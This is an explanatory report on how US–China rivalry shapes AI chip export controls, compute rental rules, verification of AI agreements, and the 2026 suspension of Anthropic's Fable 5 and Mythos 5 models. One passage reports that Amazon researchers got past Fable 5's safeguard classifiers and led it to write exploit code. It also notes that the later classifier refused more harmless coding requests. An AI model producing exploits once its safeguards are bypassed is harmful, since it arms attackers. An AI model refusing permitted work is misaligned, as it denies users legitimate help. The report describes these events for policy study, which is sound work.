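# How rivalry between states limits the sharing of AI capabilities and the international monitoring of AI development

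## What sharing and monitoring mean, and why rivalry affects both

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) restrict what their rivals can obtain from them and find out about them. In one week of November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on China's access to AI chips, and President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. By the US account, the two presidents agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both the tighter rules and the agreement.

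Capability sharing means giving another state, or its firms, the chips, computing power, models or knowledge that advanced AI requires. Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. Sharing and monitoring affect each other. For example, US export restrictions on high-end AI chips cover more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses as well as military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if sellers could reliably check how foreign buyers used the chips, the United States might protect its security without banning sales to whole countries, and American firms could sell more.

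### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build these systems using AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that perform the arithmetic of AI efficiently. Manufacturers mount the chip with its memory on a circuit board and put several boards in a server. Racks of connected servers form a cluster, and a data centre is the building that houses clusters along with their power and cooling. "Compute" is the processing power this hardware supplies.

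The developer then carries out a training run. The model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The model receives a piece of text and predicts what comes next, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The developer tests the model and then deploys it, which means running copies on many chips to answer users' requests.

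The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation):

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Baker and colleagues put an H100's peak at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 10,000 H100s run for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak, an assumed but ordinary figure, they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 180 days, so an outsider cannot tell how many operations a run used from the size of the building.

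Training an AI model produces a file. The weights of a large model may take up terabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. Chips are much harder to hide or carry off. The same paper compares the main resources that go into AI (chips, data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water) by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Chips rate highly on both measures. Algorithms are specialised but take up almost no space, and power stations are conspicuous but supply electricity for every other use too. The comparison is meant to identify what an inspector could count, but it also largely explains why governments that want to withhold AI begin with chips.

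### What one state can give another

The table lists the things that can change hands, starting with those that give the recipient most control.

| What changes hands | What the recipient can do with it | Whether the giver can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model, and strip out its safeguards | No |
| Chips | Train and run any model the chips can handle | Hardly; the seller can refuse repairs, support and newer chips |
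| Rented compute | Train and run models on someone else's chips, from a distance | Yes, though the customer keeps any weights trained so far |
| Use of a model through its provider | Send requests and keep the answers | Yes, apart from the answers already given |
| Know-how | Build better models with its own chips | No |
| Safety findings | Test for known dangers and avoid known failures | No |

Rented compute and model access through a provider are the only things a giver can cut off after sharing them. Even these, which should be the safest things to share with a rival, can give it capabilities that outlast the access. A customer who trains a model on rented chips keeps the weights, and one who collects enough answers from a model can train another model on them, a technique called distillation, to gain some of the first model's abilities.

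States usually withhold any of this through export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners. US chip controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a seller needs a licence to supply any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. The US government has also tried to control weights. A January 2025 rule, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), required licences for the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them. The Trump administration declined to enforce that rule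 and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that rented remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The rented chips are in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia.

Know-how moves with people and publications, and it moves in both directions. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, a lab that Microsoft founded in China in 1998. American ventures like this strengthened Chinese industry. But in 2015 a team at the lab introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper models, and developers everywhere adopted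 it.

Safety findings seem the easiest thing for rival states to share, but AI safety work is harder to separate from capabilities than early nuclear safety devices were from weapon designs. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. In AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful, so a state that shared a method like this would also share some capability.

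### Monitoring, verification, transparency and confidence-building

Suppose state A has agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and says it is keeping to the limit. State B wants to know whether this is true.

B can monitor A by photographing data centres from satellites, tracking chip purchases or, if A consents, reading the power meters. Monitoring that B does alone and without A's consent is called national technical means. Verification is B's judgement, based on this information, of whether A is keeping the agreement. Baker and colleagues call A the prover and B the verifier, and they divide B's job into two checks. If A declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B has to check that the run was that size and that A has no second run in a data centre it didn't declare.

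B will rarely be certain that A is following the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Even if B is confident that A stayed below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it still needs a separate argument that models below the limit are safe.

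Transparency is what a state chooses to disclose. A state might publish the size of every large training run, but without some way to check the figures, a rival would still have only that state's word that they were accurate.

A confidence-building measure requires less of states. A could promise to notify B before each large training run, or the two could set up a hotline for accidents, and A would remain free to train models as large as it liked. The idea dates from the Cold War, when rivals set up hotlines for nuclear crises and invited foreign observers to military exercises. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US and Chinese governments were planning a similar measure in November 2026, a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents.

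Writers define these terms differently. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) follow a United Nations list that counts observation, verification and transparency as kinds of confidence-building, and they say that the categories overlap. The narrower usage, which separates verification from confidence-building, is more helpful for judging what a state has given up. A gives up very little by agreeing to a hotline, but it gives up some freedom of action and some secrecy by accepting a limit on training that B can verify.

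States accept burdens like these when they expect to be safer as a result. *Coming to Terms with Security*, from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that good verification can make the parties more confident that giving up a military capability will improve their security. But Shoker and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to enter security agreements that require much transparency about their capabilities, and even more reluctant to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

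### Relative gains

An exchange can leave both sides better off and still fail, because one of them minds how much the other gets. International relations scholars call this a concern for relative gains. Let a single number stand for each state's AI capability:

- Before the exchange, A has 100 and B has 80, so A leads by 20.
- After the exchange, A has 110 and B has 100, so A leads by 10.

A has gained 10 and lost half its lead. Whether it should accept depends on how much it minds B's progress. A accepts if *a* − *kb* is greater than zero, where *a* is A's gain, *b* is B's gain, and *k* is the weight A gives to B's gain. Here *a* is 10 and *b* is 20, so A accepts only if *k* is below one half. A state with *k* = 0 cares only about its own gain, while one with *k* = 1 cares only about the gap between the two states.

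Much of the disagreement between rivals over AI policy is about *k*. Someone who expects AI to decide wars will set *k* high and turn down bargains that look obviously good to someone who sees AI as a commercial product and sets *k* low. Nobody can measure *k* or the other numbers well, so a state may refuse a bargain because of a lead it only believes it has.

The same reasoning applies to monitoring. Mutual inspections might reassure A and B equally, but if A's data centres are better, B's inspectors will learn more than A's. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the risks that rivals see in working together on AI safety. The leading state, or one that thinks it leads, fears that joint work will help the other catch up.

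The weaker side has its own reasons to refuse. Buying A's chips may help B at first but leave it dependent on a supplier that can stop selling. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, while China tried to build up its own chip industry. That is an American official's reading of Chinese motives, but it is consistent with a wish to avoid dependence.

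States concerned about relative gains can still accept some exchanges. If sharing a safety finding would prevent an accident in which each side would lose 30, both gain 30, A's lead stays at 20, and A should accept at any *k* below 1. Some real agreements come close to this. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep decisions about the use of nuclear weapons under human control. The agreement transferred no technology and gave neither side an obvious advantage. Agreements on chips or inspections seldom benefit both sides so equally.

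### Who takes part

"Washington" and "Beijing" are convenient shorthand, but neither government always takes a single position. The US Commerce Department administers export controls, but the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the chip rule of November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, but Commerce had not. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion. Two days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

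Private laboratories own most AI capability. The leading ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Chip makers have a separate interest. Nvidia, which earns money from selling chips abroad, strongly opposed the January 2025 rule and has argued that sales to China benefit the United States. Cloud companies, which rent out compute, have a similar interest.

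Allies and smaller states often learn of decisions after others have made them. The November 2026 rule required licences for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it named as places from which chips were likely to reach China. It exempted US companies that operate data centres in those countries. Singapore's government was still studying the details when *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) described the possible damage to the region's data-centre boom. Smaller states also contribute tools that the large ones use. A network of government AI safety institutes used software from Britain and Singapore in a pilot of joint model testing.

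American and Chinese researchers have kept working together despite the rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues report that scientists from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

When governments negotiate about AI, they negotiate over systems that companies own. A government that promises to disclose the size of training runs must get the figures from companies, either by persuading them or by passing a law that compels them. Companies may object that the figures would help their competitors. Companies can also act without an agreement. Shoker and colleagues point out that laboratories could carry out many confidence-building measures themselves, and some already publish their safety research. A laboratory can even give away a model's weights.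 Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, including any interested government.

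## Restricting chips and computing power

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. BIS has described the aim as limiting China's ability both to buy such chips and to make the ones most important for military advantage. The argument for the policy has four premises:

1. Building and running frontier AI takes a great deal of compute.
2. The United States and its partners control the supply of the best chips.
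3. Withholding those chips slows China more than it harms American chip makers.
4. The time gained is worth having.

The argument depends on all four. If China could buy equally good chips elsewhere, for example, a ban would cost American companies sales without slowing China.

### How much depends on compute

In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones. DeepSeek reported that training had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to stay within the 2022 US export limits. Many observers concluded that good engineering could make up for a shortage of chips.

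Efficient methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run and left out the earlier experiments, which also use compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A laboratory with more chips can also copy an efficient method, especially if it has been published, and use it on a larger scale.

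Efficiency gains limit what a chip ban can achieve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, that level takes one-ninth of the compute, so a developer with one-ninth of its rival's compute can reach the rival's present level. On these assumptions, a ban delays the weaker developer but doesn't put any level of ability permanently out of its reach. A chip shortage also limits how many users a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, which may matter as much as the size of its largest training run.

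### Who controls the supply

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. China has struggled to replace any of the three. The US foreign direct product rule also requires a US licence for certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule still applies to a covered advanced chip after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

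Washington therefore has strong control over who makes the chips and who first buys them, but weaker control over where they end up and who uses them. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top importers of its most advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese companies, apparently legally. Some of the chips probably went on to China itself, which was illegal.

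### What denial costs the supplier, and China's reply

American chip makers say that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80 per cent of US chip sales (SIA, 2024). That figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it greatly overstates what a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China puts at risk. While these chips are scarce, a supplier barred from selling them to China can also sell them to other buyers.

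The restrictions could do more harm in the long term. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei and other domestic makers, which gives those makers money to improve their chips and gives programmers a reason to write software for those chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, made a version of this argument when the United States agreed to sell China the H200 in January 2026. BIS (2026) quoted him as saying that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

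Chinese officials have predicted for some time that the controls will backfire. "Tripping others won't make you run faster," a commerce ministry spokesperson said in May 2025, according to *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) in the state-run Global Times. In November 2026, Chinese academics told the same newspaper that the latest US rule was technological containment and would not stop China's progress in AI (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

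The two complaints in this reply partly conflict, because controls that don't slow China can't contain it either. But both could be right at different times. Chinese AI companies may be short of chips now, while Chinese chip makers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. It is hard to say how much the controls have sped up China's shift to its own chips, since it was already spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022. Relaxing the controls doesn't seem to reverse that shift. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s by November 2026, ten months after they could get them under licence.

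The value of the time gained depends on what the United States does with it. A lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI soon brings a decisive military advantage, or if American companies and agencies use the time to fix security flaws before a rival's models can find them. It matters much less if China eventually has a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. Successive US policies have reflected different judgements about how much such a lead matters.

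### From the 2022 controls to the H200

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making chips, as well as goods for Chinese supercomputers and chip factories. Nvidia's H800 fell just outside the limits until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. That rule also extended the licence requirement to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in other countries. In December 2024, BIS added further controls on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need.

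The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would also have limited exports of AI chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have faced a national cap on total computing power, although individual companies could have qualified for more by meeting security conditions.

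Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partner countries. Nvidia replied that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

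Dropping the rule without replacing it caused confusion about which older requirements still applied. Some companies thought the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms might no longer need licences. A year later, BIS said they still did and that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But the same guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

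Meanwhile, the administration had loosened the controls on sales to China itself. Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow exports of the H200, an improved H100. The following month BIS stopped refusing licences by default for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X, and began to judge each application separately, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the new policy, a seller could ship no more than half as much to China as to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment, and the buyer had to screen its own customers.

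### The rule of November 2026

The November 2026 rule deals mainly with chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. For years BIS had told cloud companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because they shipped nothing to the customer. The new rule extends the controls to rentals of large amounts of AI compute. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

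The rule creates two main licence requirements for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them.

| | Remote-access control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres in any foreign country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| When a supplier needs a licence | The supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from China or another listed country more than 12 million TPP of computing power | The supplier sends the chips or servers to one of these countries or transfers them within it |
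| What is exempt | Compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter notifies BIS | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |

The exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the remote-access control has no exception for data centres that American companies run, so the control still covers an American operator in Malaysia that rents too much computing power to Chinese customers.

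The listed countries are those under US arms embargoes, plus Macau. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), they are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule sets a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among companies that the US government has approved in advance.

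TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

For Nvidia's newer and faster chips, VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

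A cluster of 750 H100s is far too small for a frontier training run, but at 40 per cent of its peak it would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. In about five months, it could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough compute abroad to train a model like V3, which surprised American observers at the end of 2024, without anyone needing a licence under the remote-access control.

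The limit applies to the combined computing power that companies from the listed countries receive at one data centre, or at several linked ones that share their work, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a training run between two connected sites. It is less clear whether the limit applies if a company rents slightly less than that amount from each of several independent operators and spreads its users' requests among them, since doing so might itself link the sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the method of adding up sites as one of the main issues for companies to raise with BIS.

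The rule also covers later uses of the chips and indirect customers. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory above the limit, the operator needs a licence for the change of use. A supplier may also need a licence if the data centre's customer is, say, a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Suppliers must ask data centres how they check who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any forbidden use.

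BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect when the government published it on 19 November. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. Data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it may allow some of these arrangements to continue.

The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access to chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose the whole rule without it. BIS also maintains that some of the rentals were already illegal because the 2023 rule covered chips that a supplier exported for a Chinese company's benefit, including chips in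 a foreign data centre where that company used more than half the compute. Companies that read the 2023 rule more narrowly now have to decide whether to report themselves.

The day after the rule's release, China's commerce ministry said that the United States had abused export controls and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It asked for consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. China has carried out threats of this kind before. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned US-bound exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. It suspended that ban during the trade truce of November 2025.

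Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the current truce runs until 10 January 2027. It will expire before the data centres' deadline unless the two governments extend it, so each could use the chip rule as a bargaining point.

Domestic politics may explain the rule's timing better than any new judgement about compute. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of chip controls who had resigned days earlier. Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, told the Global Times that it reflected political pressure and a power struggle between US departments. If either explanation is right, policy could change again just as suddenly, though the rule could still work.

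### What denial has achieved

The amount of compute that controls keep from China is smaller than the number of banned chips suggests, because China has other ways to obtain it:

compute denied = compute China would have bought − compute it still buys legally − smuggled compute − compute it rents abroad − extra domestic compute built because of the controls

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would be able to make at most 200,000 such chips that year. If both estimates are roughly right, the number of chips smuggled in 2024 was comparable to Huawei's output in 2025, and many of the smuggled chips were better. The range for smuggling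 is so wide because researchers have to work from court cases, press reports and resellers' advertisements.

The Institute for Progress projects that rented compute supplies a quarter of China's AI capacity. If so, the November rule might substantially reduce that capacity, provided that BIS refuses most licences and Chinese companies can't find replacements. In early December 2026 it was too soon to tell, because data centres serving Chinese customers still had more than two months to apply for licences.

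Nobody can observe how much compute China would have bought without export controls, or how many of Huawei's chips exist because of the controls. This makes it difficult to say how much compute the United States has denied China, even with good data on everything else.

Many people look instead at how far Chinese models trail American ones. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch based the estimate on an index that combines many tests of AI ability.

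A seven-month lag is compatible with controls that work well or do very little, since without them it might have been two months or still seven. American laboratories had a head start. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first controls, so the controls can't explain why GPT-4 came first. They may have delayed the Chinese models that later matched it, but so may differences in money, staff and data. Chinese developers can shorten the lag by learning from published research and training on the answers of American models. Some also shortened it by buying large numbers of Nvidia chips before the rules tightened.

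Measuring a lead in months can also hide a growing difference in resources. Suppose frontier developers use four times as much training compute each year. The leader then uses 4^(7/12), or about 2.2, times as much compute as a developer seven months behind. If growth speeds up to tenfold a year, the same seven-month lag means a factor of 3.8.

Tests of the best models may not show the main effect of chip restrictions. A country short of chips can concentrate them on a few training runs and produce models close to the frontier, but have too few left to run those models for millions of companies or for its armed forces. An analyst would need to know how much AI each country runs to tell whether this is happening, and neither government publishes that.

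### How chip controls help and hinder monitoring

The controls produce some of the information that an agreement on AI would need. Suppliers using the exemption for American companies in the five countries must give BIS a monthly report of the chips' recipients, the recipients' ultimate owners, and the chips' destination, model and quantity. Under the H200 policy, sellers must list the remote users from China and several other countries who would have access to the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A verifier could compare such records with a state's own declarations, and a chip registry would extend this approach.

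These records have large gaps. The monthly reports cover American-owned data centres, which worry US officials least, and leave out Huawei's chips and smuggled chips. The reports also go to the US government, and China would have little reason to trust a count kept by its rival.

An export ban can make a country's total compute harder to estimate even while reducing it. Imagine a country with 100,000 AI chips, 90,000 of them openly imported. An outsider with access to the sellers' records can account for those 90,000. If the same country had faced a ban from the start, it might have smuggled in 30,000 chips and made 40,000 at home. It would have less compute, but its rivals would find the total much harder to estimate.

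Export controls also give operators a reason to refuse inspection. Suppose China agreed to limit the size of training runs and let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres. Inspectors who read the serial numbers on Nvidia chips might be able to trace the buyers, and the United States could then prosecute or blacklist the smugglers. An operator with smuggled chips would want to hide them even if it had kept to the training limit. The Chinese government might also hesitate to let inspectors see how many chips its domestic makers could supply, since that would show Washington where further restrictions would hurt.

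Chinese law could also hinder inspections. In May 2025, after the United States issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped carry out the measures might be breaking Chinese law, according to Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. A Chinese data centre would want a clear legal assurance that giving chip records to an American inspector didn't count as helping to carry out such measures.

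Countries that host data centres have similar worries. When BIS considers licences for the five named countries, it looks at how well each one cooperates with US export enforcement, and the US government has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia and Singapore would therefore find it hard to convince China that inspections of data centres on their territory were neutral.

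An agreement could forbid inspectors from sharing anything they learned about where chips came from. The United States would then have to leave smugglers alone even when inspectors had found evidence against them, giving up part of its embargo to monitor the limit.

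## Restricting access to models

A provider that keeps a model's weights in its own data centre can cut off one customer or all of them within minutes, but a chip maker cannot cut off access to chips it has already sold.

But a model provider knows much less about its customers than a chip seller does. Chip sellers ship large orders to a fairly small number of buyers and can ask each one who owns it. A popular model has millions of users, and many of them reach it through another company's software. The provider may see only an account, a payment card and an IP address, none of which proves a user's nationality. The provider also can't take back answers that a competitor has collected for distillation.

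In 2026 the US government began to treat the use of AI models as something it could license, much as it licenses chips. The first dispute was over Anthropic's Mythos models, and most of the countries that lost access were American allies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Criminals could use it to break into the same systems that a bank could use it to repair, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase but no European bank, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The model found thousands of serious flaws within days. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed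 271 flaws after a single round of testing.

Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 organisations, and the White House objected. Officials argued that nobody could safely distribute a model that writes exploits, and that the secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group didn't exist yet. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was already using Mythos, and the US Treasury had asked for it.

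In late April Germany's central bank urged the European Union to demand access to Anthropic's model, arguing that European banks couldn't otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had it. Switzerland's financial regulator, by contrast, warned that sudden, broad access could overwhelm Swiss banks' security incident teams. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter on 4 May without reaching a result. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that a week later the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access.

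Washington was one obstacle, but Anthropic had also chosen the first partners itself. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer quotes, suggested that it wanted testers with a proven record, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and called the Commission's AI Office "an unknown quantity". OpenAI, which faced the same US government, was by then sharing its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses.

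### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers likely to help an attacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person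 familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes' notice and had not previously been told of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if officials pressed Amodei about the problem without saying that they might use export controls.

In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

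Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

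Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. If that is right, the order denied allies an ability that they could get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials could reasonably have feared that a method that exposed a minor ability might also expose a dangerous one.

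On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press quotes the government's letter, which also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also refused harmless coding requests more often.

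### Which foreign bodies had access

Press reports differ on what Europe lost. The Next Web wrote in early May that no European government had access to Mythos, but this can only refer to the EU. In late June, its *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) said that access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would have been the first outside the United States and Britain.

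The June article also contradicts itself. It lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off, yet says that Anthropic was still negotiating with ENISA days earlier. Later events support the account of ongoing negotiations. On 1 July a Commission spokesman was still hoping to gain access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. He did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 until 10 September, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of access in June, rather than existing access. The claim about NATO appears in the same sentence as the mistaken claim about ENISA, so it needs better evidence.

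Most Europeans lost access to Fable 5 three days after its release. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. The prime minister's office asked for a British exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance".

The order could also have hindered safety testing. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but most of its staff are presumably foreign nationals under US law, so they would have needed a licence to continue testing.

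### Why the order reached allies

The sequence of events suggests that officials made a security decision in a hurry. They learned of a way around the safeguards, failed to agree with Anthropic on a remedy and used the legal power available to them. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States had no standard way to assess such a flaw and no milder remedy for it. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, says in his commentary *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies.

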